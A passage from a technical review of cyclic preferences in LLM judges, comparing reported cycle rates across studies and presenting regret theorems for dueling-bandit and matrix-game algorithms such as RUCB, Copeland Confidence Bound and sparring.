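Soft deviation is the average gap between the observed and predicted probabilities over the three pairs. Xu and colleagues measure the gap with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. A judge can have a large soft deviation without any cycle. If it prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, the model predicts that it will prefer A to C with probability 0.99. If the actual probability is 0.55, the fit is poor, but A still beats both B and C.

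Xu and colleagues chose four trios of models with different gaps in quality. The table shows the share of instructions for which the verdicts violated transitivity, first with their tie rule and then counting only strict cycles.

| Models that wrote the responses | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (all far apart) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
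| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (best two close) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, an early GPT-4 (all close) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, violations of transitivity were more common when the models being judged were closer in quality. Xu and colleagues found the same trend across all trios of 20 models.

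Cycles are a minority of the transitivity violations that Xu and colleagues report at rates of 4% to 8% and 21% to 23%. Three comparisons that can each end in a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible outcomes. Of these, 14 violate transitivity, and only two of those 14 are cycles. The other 12 include "A ties with B, B ties with C, A beats C", which even a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly can produce. If its scores for A, B and C are 0.18, 0.09 and 0, it prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.52, which count as ties, and A to C with probability 0.54, which counts as a win.

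The tie rule accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo has such strong position bias that its preferences in the two orders often cancel out and average near one half. Without the tie rule, it has no more cycles than GPT-4-Turbo. Its soft deviation is still about twice as high (0.26, against 0.11 to 0.14), but Xu and colleagues define that measure as an average over separate calls, so position bias can raise it even when the preferences cancel out.

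When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycle among the 20 models. A cycle did appear when they used only one call per comparison, with the responses in random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The lack of cycles in the full averages helps anyone compiling a leaderboard, but it is less useful for training, where the model has to learn which response to give to each prompt.

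### Why the reported rates differ

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68%, using a different kind of measure. Qwen2.5-Max compared seven responses to each AlpacaEval question, judging each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The 68% is the share of responses that belong to a cluster of three or more in which a chain of wins or ties leads from each response to every other. Clusters that consisted only of ties were excluded.

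A few ties can make this number very high. Suppose a judge ranks the seven responses perfectly, except that its verdict on each pair of neighbours depends on which response it sees first, which counts as a tie. These ties link the whole ranking into one cluster, so the measure is 100% even though there is no cycle of strict preferences. This case is plausible, because a judge is probably most sensitive to presentation order when two responses are close in quality.

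Jahan and colleagues tested judges on long answers to questions, taking the majority of three calls. They report violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. These rates may also overstate the share of cyclic triples, because the total may exclude triples they call "not testable", such as those in which B beats both A and C, so the remaining comparison cannot complete a cycle. They do not say whether they excluded these triples.

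If the test left out every triple in which the first two verdicts had already ruled out a cycle, the reported rates need a large correction. In a ranked triple with randomly assigned letters, B is in the middle only one time in three, and only then could the comparison of A with C complete a cycle. The test would therefore discard two thirds of the ranked triples and none of the cyclic ones. Correcting for this gives rates of about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

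Liu and colleagues tested more recent judges on groups of four responses from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They dropped ties and counted a group as cyclic if it contained a cycle. GPT-5.2 was cyclic on 5.0% of groups and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8.2%. Four responses make four triples, and if there are no ties, a cyclic group has one or two cyclic triples, so the rate per triple is about 1.3% to 2.5% for GPT-5.2 and 2.1% to 4.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

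In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, on one criterion at a time. For coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge, but between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, one judge's verdicts had at least one cycle for 67% of documents.

| Study | Reported rate | What the rate counts | Approximate share of triples that are cyclic |
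|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Triples that violate transitivity, including through ties | 0.25–2.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | The same | 0.25–2.0% |
| Gupta and Kumar, coherence | 0.8–4.1% | Cyclic triples | 0.8–4.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0–8.2% | Groups of four responses that contain a cycle | 1.3–4.1% |
| Jahan and colleagues | 4.7–15.3% | Cyclic triples, perhaps only among testable ones | 1.6–5.7% if so |
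| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Max | 68% | Responses in a cluster linked by wins or ties | Cannot be converted |

Most of the disagreement between the studies disappears when their results are expressed in the same units. Typically, between 1% and 5% of triples are cyclic, well below the 25% expected from a judge that picks each winner at random. I see no clear sign that newer judges produce fewer cycles, but the studies used different responses, so comparisons across them are rough.

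A learner can meet cycles often even when the rate per triple is low, because the number of triples grows roughly with the cube of the number of responses. Eight responses make 56 triples. If 1.4% of triples were cyclic, independently of each other, about 55% of documents would contain a cycle. Gupta and Kumar measured that rate for GPT-4o-mini and found cycles in 47% of documents. For Mistral Small, with a rate of 4.1%, the same calculation gives 90%, but they found cycles in only 50%, so its cycles were concentrated in particular documents. In the worst one, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, more than the average of 14 expected if a coin toss decided each comparison.

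These rates also include cycles among weak responses, which matter less to a learner.

### Position bias

Xu and colleagues looked separately at instructions on which GPT-4-Turbo picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. In the closest trio of models, its verdicts violated transitivity on only one of these 217 instructions, compared with 67 of the other 588. Part of this difference would exist even if position bias caused no violations, because close pairs make a judge more sensitive to order and also make cycles more likely. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that position bias causes most violations.

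Another result suggests that position bias isn't the whole explanation. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo reason in writing before it answered, its verdicts depended less on order, and the number of instructions with fully consistent verdicts rose from 217 to 301. If position bias were the only cause of strict cycles, their number should have fallen, but it rose from 23 to 47.

The verdict also depends on how researchers combine the two orders. Suppose a judge prefers A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second. The average is 0.6, a modest preference for A. If the researcher records only the more likely answer each time, the two verdicts contradict each other and the result is a tie. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that in 92 of 120 comparisons, averages over a judge's probabilities agreed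 with benchmark labels more often than its most likely answers did. They also tested judges that score each response separately. When GPT-4o's most likely scores for two responses were tied, its average scores still favored the right response 72% of the time. Many recorded ties therefore hide a real preference, and they inflate any measure that counts ties as violations.

To rule out position bias as the cause of a cycle, a tester needs to show the judge each of the three pairs in both orders and get the same winner both times. If the cycle comes only from position bias, each pair's winner changes when the order is swapped, so all three pairs count as ties. A developer who shows each pair in only one order will train on the bias, even if the judge gives the same verdict many times.

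### Random errors

Liu and colleagues attribute cycles mainly to noise. In their model, the responses have a true ranking and each verdict agrees with it with probability p, independently of the others. A triple can then form a cycle in two ways. Either the two neighbouring pairs come out right and the outer pair wrong, or the reverse. The total probability is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

From this we can calculate how much noise would produce the observed cycles. Qwen3-32B, the judge that Liu and colleagues used for training, had cycles in 6.7% of groups of four with their main prompt. Ignoring ties, that corresponds to cycles in 1.7% to 3.4% of triples, which would require random errors in about 2% to 3.5% of verdicts. But the judge disagreed with the benchmark's labels on about 14% of comparisons. Under the noise model, most of its mistakes must therefore be systematic and would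 not produce cycles.

Liu and colleagues support their account with a simulation in which 85% of the verdicts their method removes are errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulation starts from a true ranking and adds random errors, so every cycle in it comes from an error. It shows that the method works if cycles come from errors, but it cannot test whether real judges' cycles do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real judges may weigh several qualities and have genuinely intransitive preferences.

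Asking a judge the same question repeatedly is a better test, as it was in Birnbaum's experiments with people. If the judge's errors are random, its answers will sometimes differ, and taking the majority answer over many calls will remove most of the cycles, whereas a real cycle will remain. Jahan and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero and took a majority vote over three calls, but the judges still produced cycles. Variation between calls is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of those cycles.

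"Noise" can also mean a consistent effect: a judge may react to an irrelevant phrase in a response every time it sees the same pair. A psychologist might call this an error, but repeating the question won't remove it. The effect is part of the preference matrix, so for a learner it is as real as any other preference.

### Several orderings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different calls. Such a model would resemble Condorcet's three voters, as well as people who change their minds from one choice to the next, a possibility raised in the dispute over human choices.

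Seven models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, compared every pair in sets of 50 items. The questions were which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The prompts used four wordings and presented each pair in both orders. The test for a single ranking fitted win probabilities that depend only on the gap between two items' Borda scores, then compared violations of strong stochastic transitivity in the real data with those in 1,000 datasets simulated from the fit. The real violations were significantly larger in nearly all cases, even within a single wording and order, so neither prompt wording nor position bias can account for them.

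A violation of strong stochastic transitivity need not be a cycle, so these results do not show how often cycles occur. Some of the violations are cycles, though. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with some probability of choosing at random. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. Some of the components are easy to interpret. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver 41st of the 50 cities in its main component but third in two others. This difference looks like confusion about one fact rather than a conflict of values.

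The mixture of rankings does not explain all the violations, however. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had larger violations than most of the other models, yet its fitted mixture had only one component. Gemma 4 31B also had a single component on half-lives and on the car dilemmas, despite significant violations on both. Chawla and colleagues note that they cannot distinguish a mixture from errors correlated across comparisons. Their items are also not responses to a prompt, although choosing the funnier joke is close to what a judge of creative writing does.

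The triangle inequality from research on human choices can test whether a judge's verdicts fit a mixture of rankings. Under a mixture, the three probabilities around a cycle add up to at most 2, so a total clearly above 2 would be evidence against one. The total has to come from the judge's probabilities or from answers sampled at an ordinary temperature, because setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise can turn a mild cycle into a completely consistent one. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 2/3 each, the total is 2, but at temperature zero the judge gives the same three verdicts every time and the total is 3.

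Yu and colleagues suggest conflicting criteria as another source of real cycles. One way to test this is to fix the criterion, and Gupta and Kumar still found cycles when they did, so a conflict between criteria such as coherence and fluency cannot explain them. They ruled out the other explanations less thoroughly. They made three calls per pair, which cannot be split evenly between the two orders, so position bias may have contributed.

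### Removing cycles from the feedback

If cycles are errors, removing them should improve the feedback. Yu and colleagues tested this on training data for judges. Within each cluster, they ranked responses by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with the ranking, about 20% of the data. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. The share of responses in cyclic clusters fell from 64% with the full data to 50% with the filtered data, while removing a random 20% made little difference. But agreement with human judgments rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

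Liu and colleagues remove cycles during training. For each prompt, their method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), has the judge compare all the responses in a group and finds an ordering that conflicts with few verdicts. It drops the conflicting verdicts and rewards each response with its remaining wins minus losses. Qwen3-14B trained this way scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 51.6% when the reward was the plain win rate. With five runs of each, the gap is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Removing verdicts from cycles at random also gave 51.6%.

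A low cycle rate is not a good target in itself. When Liu and colleagues varied the judge's prompt, the prompt with the fewest cycles (2.3% of groups) also had the lowest accuracy (77%), while the one with the most cycles (6.7%) had the highest (86%). Cautious prompts led to more ties, and a judge that calls every comparison a tie never produces a cycle. Gupta and Kumar found no consistent benefit from repairing cycles when they ranked summarization systems, but few of their triples were cyclic, so there was little to repair.

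The effect of a repair on training depends on what caused the cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The plain win rate gives all three the same reward, so training doesn't favour any of them. TCR might drop the verdict for C over A, which gives A a score of 1, B a score of 0 and C a score of −1. This is an improvement if that verdict was a mistake. But if the cycle reflects the judge's real preferences, training will push the model towards A and away from C, even though the judge prefers C to A.

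## Theorems on dueling bandits without a Condorcet winner

If judges' preferences really do form a cycle, the outcome of learning depends on the learner's objective. Researchers have worked this out most fully for dueling bandits in which the K options and the preference matrix stay fixed for all T rounds.

### RUCB and its guarantee

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, extended the optimistic bandit algorithm to duels. Their algorithm, RUCB, records how often each option has beaten each of the others. In round t it takes three steps:

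1. For every pair, it computes an optimistic estimate of the probability that i beats j, u(i,j) = w + √(α ln t / n). Here n is the number of duels between i and j so far, w is the share that i won, and α sets the caution. A pair that has never met gets an estimate above one half in both directions.
2. It picks a champion from the options whose optimistic estimates are at least one half against every opponent. These are the options that could still be the Condorcet winner.
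3. It picks as challenger the option with the highest optimistic estimate against the champion. The champion itself is eligible, with an estimate fixed at one half. RUCB therefore compares an option with itself only when every other option would lose to it even on an optimistic view.

The proof that this works uses the Condorcet winner, W, twice. Suppose every confidence interval contains the true probability. Then W always qualifies as a possible champion. Now suppose RUCB pairs another champion i with a challenger j. The estimate u(i,j) must be at least one half, or i could not be champion. The estimate u(j,i) must be at least u(W,i), or RUCB would have sent W as the challenger, and u(W,i) is at least P(W,i). The interval for P(i,j) therefore stretches from one half or higher down to P(i,W) or lower. If Δ is the margin by which i loses to W, the length of the interval, 2√(α ln t / n), is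 at least Δ. This can hold only while

n ≤ 4α ln t / Δ².

With α = 1, once the intervals are reliable, two options that each lose to W 60% of the time will be compared at most about 5,500 times in a million rounds. Regret therefore grows only logarithmically. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) gives RUCB's regret as order K log T, the same order as the problem's lower bound.

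Assuming a Condorcet winner seemed safe at the time. Zoghi and colleagues tested RUCB on 64 search rankers. At every subset size, more than 97% of the subsets of these rankers had a Condorcet winner, although cycles among the other rankers became common as the subsets grew. The Microsoft search data described earlier gave weaker support for the assumption when the set of rankers was large.

### RUCB on the five responses

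In the five-response example, A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats the next 80% of the time. All three beat D and E 55% of the time, and D beats E 95% of the time. There is no Condorcet winner, so enough duels will disqualify every champion.

With α = 1 and t around 10,000, A drops out once it has met C about 100 times, because its winning rate of 0.2 plus the bonus is then below one half. B and C drop out in the same way, and E drops out after only about 45 duels with D. D, the Borda winner, drops out last because it loses so narrowly. Its winning rate of 0.45 plus the bonus falls below one half only after about 3,700 duels with one of A, B or C. Until then D is usually the only possible champion, so RUCB spends thousands of rounds testing it.

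After that, no response qualifies as champion, so RUCB draws one at random from all the responses. The challenger is usually the response with the best record against that champion.

| Champion drawn | Usual challenger | Challenger's chance of winning | Copeland regret of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | A | 0.80 | 0 |
| C | B | 0.80 | 0 |
| D | A, B or C | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| E | D | 0.95 | 1.25 |

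Each champion comes up in a fifth of the rounds, so the Copeland regret averages 0.35 a round and never declines. Eventually no response qualifies again, because the duels that disqualified it now accumulate in proportion to t, while the confidence bonuses that could in principle readmit it grow only with ln t.

RUCB's play does better on the von Neumann test. In the long run, A, B and C each fill about 23% of the places in its duels, D fills 20% and E 10%, and the best fixed opponent gains only 0.015 a round against this mixture. RUCB does this well only because the cycle is symmetrical. If A beat B by a larger margin, the von Neumann winner would give more weight to C, but RUCB would still draw its champions evenly.

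When RUCB is stopped, it returns the option that has beaten the most others in its records, which here would be A, B or C. It can therefore identify a Copeland winner even though its play never settles on one. For a search engine that shows users the results of every duel, the options RUCB plays matter more than the one it returns. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi and colleagues ran RUCB on five search rankers with no Condorcet winner, and its regret grew linearly until it exceeded the range of their plot.

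### Optimism about the number of wins

RUCB breaks down without a Condorcet winner because it looks for options that could plausibly beat every other option, and none does. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* instead applies optimism to the number of opponents an option beats. At least one option always has the highest number, so the data can never rule out every candidate.

The resulting algorithm, Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB), computes a lower estimate for each pair as well as an upper one. An option's optimistic score is the number of opponents it might beat, and its pessimistic score is the number it almost certainly beats. In outline, each round goes as follows:

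1. CCB removes from a shortlist any option whose optimistic score is below another option's pessimistic score.
2. It draws a champion from the options with the highest optimistic score, usually preferring those on the shortlist.
3. It picks the opponent with the highest upper estimate against the champion, leaving out opponents that it already knows to be stronger.

For each option, CCB also keeps a list of opponents that have convincingly beaten it, and often picks the challenger from this list. If later duels contradict a list, CCB resets its lists.

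In the example, once CCB's confidence bounds show that C beats A, A's optimistic score falls from 4 to 3, and further duels between them cannot change it. RUCB would keep pairing A with C, but the exclusion in step 3 makes CCB check A's other duels instead. Once the bounds settle those too, CCB compares A with itself, which has no Copeland regret. B and C also have three wins, so CCB keeps drawing its champion at random from all three.

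If there are no exact ties, CCB's expected regret is of order

(K² + (C + L)K ln T) / Δ²,

where C is the number of Copeland winners, L is the number of opponents that beat each of them, and Δ now measures how clearly the duels separate winners from other options. When C and L are small, this is of order K² + K log T. The K² term can dominate for a very long time. Zoghi and colleagues note that Bing ran 200 experiments at once, and that with 200 options, K log T would overtake K² only after more rounds than there have been nanoseconds in the age of the universe.

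Their second algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits, removes this term. To test an option, it draws a random opponent, repeats the duel until the stronger of the two is clear, and records a reward of 1 if that is the option being tested and 0 otherwise. An option's average reward is the share of opponents it beats, so an ordinary bandit algorithm can find the winner. Scalable Copeland Bandits has regret of order K log K log T, but it can waste many duels on two poor options that are almost evenly matched. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) derives the lowest regret that any consistently good algorithm can have as T grows and gives an algorithm that attains it. The exploration must establish an upper limit on the number of opponents that beat one winner and a lower limit on the number that beat each other option.

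Optimistic exploration can achieve logarithmic regret even when preferences form a cycle, provided the target is a Copeland winner. Dudík and colleagues object to this target because a Copeland winner can lose to an option that is not one. In their five-option example, mentioned earlier, a user shown the only Copeland winner and the first option would choose the first option 75% of the time.

Their other objection is the clone problem described earlier, which counting ties differently doesn't solve. Dudík and colleagues show that after someone adds an exact copy of A, the option in B's position is never a Copeland winner, whether a tie counts as a win, a loss or neither.

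CCB's guarantee excludes exact ties, but a near-copy of an option causes the same problem. Without a near-copy, CCB mixes A, B and C evenly, and no opponent can gain an advantage. Suppose we add A′, which has the same record as A against the other four options and beats A 51% of the time. Now A′ and C have four wins each, while A and B have three. CCB eventually alternates between A′ and C, and an opponent who always plays C wins 65% of the time. This seems a serious objection to using CCB when many options are near-duplicates.

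### The price of learning Borda scores

A learner can find the Borda winner using the reduction to an ordinary bandit described earlier, in which each option is compared with random opponents. In the RUCB paper, Zoghi and colleagues remark that the Borda winner therefore needs no special methods.

In *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) define the best option as the Borda winner. They prove that without further assumptions, the number of duels needed to find it is proportional to the sum of 1/gap² over the other options, where an option's gap is how far its Borda score falls below the winner's. In the five-response example, A, B and C each score 0.05 below D, and E scores 0.225 below D, so the sum is about 1,220. Their algorithm needs fewer duels when the preference matrix has a particular sparse structure.

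This result supports a practical argument for the Borda winner. The number of duels depends on the gaps between average scores, so the learner never has to determine which option wins a close pair. If A and D were almost tied, a learner that counts wins might need an enormous number of duels to find out whether A had two wins or three, while a Borda learner would only need to establish that the two were close. However, Borda scores also have the clone problem.

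Finding the Borda winner is also easier than keeping regret low, because both options in a duel count towards regret. A learner that had settled on D but still drew its opponents at random would add about 0.09 to its regret each round from the opponents alone. It eventually has to stop exploring and compare D with itself.

Exploration can be expensive. D has the highest Borda score only because of its record against E, so the learner cannot discover its lead without showing E, the worst response. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) turns this kind of difficulty into a lower bound. To tell the best option from others that are almost as good, the learner must use bad options often enough, and each such duel has a substantial cost. If the best option leads by ε, the learner either pays for about K/ε² costly duels or risks losing ε in every round. Its regret is therefore at least of order

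min(εT, K/ε²).

The two terms are equal when ε = (K/T)^(1/3), which gives a worst-case regret of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3). With five options and a million rounds, this is about 17,000, compared with about 2,200 for √(KT), a typical worst-case rate for ordinary bandits.

The T^(2/3) lower bound in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* allows the preference matrix to change from round to round. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves a lower bound with the same growth rate for fixed preference probabilities, so changing preferences are not the cause of the slow rate. It also gives an algorithm that explores first and then commits, which nearly matches the bound. Both lower bounds describe the worst case, in which the gap makes regret as large as possible for the given number of rounds. If the gap stays fixed as T grows, a learner can explore until it is confident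 and then commit, and its regret grows only logarithmically.

### Sparring towards the von Neumann winner

A von Neumann winner is a mixture, so a learner that ends by comparing one option with itself will generally not find it. The usual method is sparring, which *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2014) introduced as a heuristic. Two ordinary bandit learners each choose one side of the duel. The learner whose option wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. Sparring performed very well in the paper's experiments, but the paper does not prove a regret bound that would explain this.

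Each learner faces an opponent that keeps changing, so its bandit algorithm must handle rewards that follow no fixed distribution. A no-regret learner may earn less than the best single option would have earned against the same sequence of opponents, but its average shortfall, r, goes to zero over time.

A short argument shows why this is enough. Let x be the left learner's average play and y the right learner's. The left learner's winning rate is at least P(i,y) − r for every option i, and therefore also for any mixture of options, including y itself. Since y beats itself exactly half the time, the left learner wins at least 1/2 − r of the duels. The right learner then wins at most 1/2 + r. But its winning rate is also at least P(j,x) − r for every option j. So for every j,

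P(j,x) ≤ 1/2 + 2r.

No option beats the left learner's average play by more than 2r, so that average is approximately a von Neumann winner. The proof doesn't require the options to have a ranking, so the bound also holds when preferences are cyclic.

Dudík and colleagues carried this out with Exp4.P, a bandit algorithm that learns which policy to follow when the best choice depends on context, such as a user's query. With N policies, its regret is at most of order √(KT ln(N/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, even if an adversary changes the preferences every round. Because N appears inside a logarithm, even a million policies add little regret, but the algorithm has to store a weight for each one. For larger collections, they give two algorithms that use a standard classification routine and never list the policies, with regret that grows as T^(2/3).

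Sparring's guarantee applies to the average play, and the current play may never settle. In *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020) had two copies of Exp3 play rock-paper-scissors against each other for 1,000 rounds and repeated the experiment 100 times. Exp3 gives each option a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated total reward. The two copies oscillated around the even mixture without converging to it, sometimes winning and sometimes losing. A company that deployed only the final policy could get one that is easy to beat.

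The meaning of low regret also depends on how regret is measured. Dudík and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed opponent in hindsight. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* scores each choice by its expected result against the von Neumann winner. In the five-response example, A ties with the even mixture of A, B and C, so a learner that always chose A would have no regret on the second measure, even though C beats A 80% of the time. Of the two measures, only low regret against the best fixed opponent shows that a learner's average play is close to a von Neumann winner.

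The √K factor in the sparring bound can be improved when the von Neumann winner gives weight to few options. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a 2016 algorithm by Balsubramani and colleagues that uses confidence bounds to eliminate options that cannot belong to the von Neumann winner and lets two learners spar over the rest. If the von Neumann winner is unique and gives weight to s options, regret is of order √(sT), apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the preference matrix. In the example, s is 3, and it would still be 3 if we added a hundred responses that lost to A, B and C. Small values of s may be common, since Dudík and colleagues never found one above five in the Microsoft search data.

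### Optimism in games with unknown payoffs

A dueling bandit is a zero-sum game if the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Option i then earns 2P(i,j) − 1 on average against option j. The best mixture of options guarantees an average payoff of zero, which is the value of the game. A Condorcet winner corresponds to a pure equilibrium, in which each player always chooses the same option. Without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is usually mixed.

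O'Donoghue and colleagues study general zero-sum games in which a learner controls one player and sees the opponent's choices and a noisy payoff. Their version of the upper-confidence method replaces every entry of the payoff matrix with an optimistic estimate, then plays an equilibrium mixture of the resulting matrix. Unlike RUCB, this algorithm never runs out of candidates, because every matrix has an equilibrium.

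Their measure is Nash regret, which is T times the value of the game minus the learner's total payoff. They prove that for an m-by-k game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the Nash regret is at most

1 + 2√(mkT ln(2mkT²)).

This holds against any opponent, including one that knows the true matrix and the learner's current mixture. The proof uses the standard optimism argument. When every estimate is too high, the optimistic game is worth at least as much as the real one. If the learner earns less than it expected, the entry responsible must have had a wide confidence interval, and the new observation narrows it.

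The guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. With five options, a million rounds and winning probabilities as payoffs, the bound is about 56,000. A player who always chose D in the five-response example would lose at most 50,000, since no response beats D by more than 0.05. After 100 million rounds, the bound is about 640,000, while a player who always chose D could lose five million.

Optimism in games has to be deterministic. Thompson sampling, a popular alternative for ordinary bandits, draws a random matrix that is plausible given the data and plays the best strategy for it. O'Donoghue and colleagues construct a game in which this fails. The learner has two options and the opponent has two replies:

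| | Learner's first option | Learner's second option |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's first reply | r | 0 |
| Opponent's second reply | 0 | −1 |

The learner knows only that r is equally likely to be 1 or −1. It is actually 1, so the first option is always better. The opponent knows r and always gives the second reply, so the learner never observes r. Half the time, Thompson sampling draws r = −1, in which case the best strategy is to pick each option half the time. It therefore picks the second option in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time, however long the game runs. An optimistic learner assumes that r is 1 and always picks the first option, so it has no regret even though it never learns r.

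This counterexample doesn't rule out Thompson sampling for dueling bandits. Preference games are symmetric, but the game in the counterexample isn't, and its opponent knows more than the learner. When two copies of Thompson sampling played rock-paper-scissors against each other, they did well. Against an opponent that knew the payoffs and always played the best response, Thompson sampling lost heavily, while the upper-confidence method did not.

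The same paper gives an example of how a learner's target affects its play. An opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. Exp3 will learn to play rock, which earns the most against this opponent, while the upper-confidence method will learn to play each move with equal probability. This even mixture wins less, but it is safe if the opponent changes.

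### Why mixed equilibria are harder to learn

The bounds for CCB and RUCB are logarithmic in T, while those for sparring and matrix games grow as √T. Part of the reason is that a mixture requires exact proportions, whereas finding a Condorcet winner only requires the learner to know which side of one half each relevant probability is on. Once it is confident of that, an error of 0.01 in its estimates doesn't affect its play.

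In a mixed equilibrium, an error of 0.01 in an estimated margin still causes a loss. For a cycle of three options, the von Neumann winner gives each option a weight proportional to the margin between the other two. In the five-response example, each margin is 0.30. If the learner estimates A's margin over B at 0.31, it gives C a weight of 34.1% and A and B 33.0% each, and an opponent that always plays B gains about 0.003 a round. Reducing the standard error of one estimate to 0.01 takes about 1,600 duels, and halving it takes four times as many. The loss per round therefore shrinks like 1/√t, and the total over T rounds is of order √T.

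*On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023) proves that several natural algorithms have regret of at least this order, including the upper-confidence method for matrix games and the strategy of estimating the matrix and playing the equilibrium of the estimate. The lower bound for the second strategy holds even if the learner receives a noisy observation of the entire matrix every round.

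Logarithmic regret is also possible in games when the equilibrium is pure. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis, 2025) gives an algorithm that controls both players and eliminates pairs of choices that cannot be close to a pure equilibrium. Its regret is of order log(TΔ²)/Δ, where Δ is the gap to the equilibrium. In a preference cycle without a Condorcet winner, the algorithm would eliminate every pair given enough data, the same weakness that RUCB has.

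Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, cover both cases with one algorithm. Two copies of a bandit learner called Tsallis-INF play each other, which in a dueling bandit is simply sparring. If the equilibrium mixtures give weight to a options for one player and b for the other, each player's regret is at most of order

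√((a + b − 2)T) + c log T,

where c depends on how clearly the remaining options fall short. With a unique Condorcet winner, a and b are both 1, so the √T term disappears. The players' current choices then converge as well as their averages. In the five-response example a and b are both 3, and the first term is √(4T). The bound also improves when the equilibrium puts nearly all its weight on one option, because such an equilibrium is almost pure.

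Another way to get a logarithmic rate is to lower the target. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares the learner with the best payoff that a single option can guarantee. In the five-response example that option is D, which wins at least 45% of the time, whereas the von Neumann winner guarantees 50%. The paper's optimistic algorithm, Maximin-UCB, picks the single option with the best worst case in the optimistic matrix and has logarithmic regret on this measure. Against an opponent that always gave the best reply, it would settle on D and keep falling 0.05 short of the game's value each round. The paper also proves that when no pure equilibrium exists, Tsallis-INF has bounded regret on this measure, because its total shortfall from the game's value is at most order √T, while the target is below that value by a fixed amount every round.

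O'Donoghue and colleagues conjectured that no algorithm could achieve logarithmic Nash regret in every game against every opponent. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) comes within one logarithmic factor of that rate, with an algorithm whose regret in any finite game is at most a constant times log² T. The constant depends on the payoff matrix, so it may be very large for some games.

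The algorithm, Optimistic Payoff Balancing, starts like other optimistic methods by assigning the highest possible payoff to entries it has rarely seen. It then computes a mixture near the estimated equilibrium and adjusts it after each of the opponent's choices. These adjustments avoid the √T loss because an opponent can profit from an error in the learner's mixture only by favoring certain replies. In the example above, the opponent has to keep playing B. A learner that sees this can shift some weight to A, which beats B, and recover its losses. The learner must be able to see the opponent's choices, and Zhang notes that regret of order √T is otherwise unavoidable even in some two-by-two games.

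A dueling learner always sees both choices because it makes them itself, but that doesn't guarantee it can reach the von Neumann winner at Zhang's rate. Nash regret only compares the learner's payoff with the value of the game, and a learner that compares A with itself forever gets exactly that value. Two copies of Zhang's algorithm could therefore both have low Nash regret while their average play remained easy to beat. The proof for sparring needs the stronger guarantee that each learner does nearly as well as its best fixed option in hindsight, and the bounds for that guarantee still grow as √T when preferences form a cycle.

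## Theorems on optimistic exploration with a reward model

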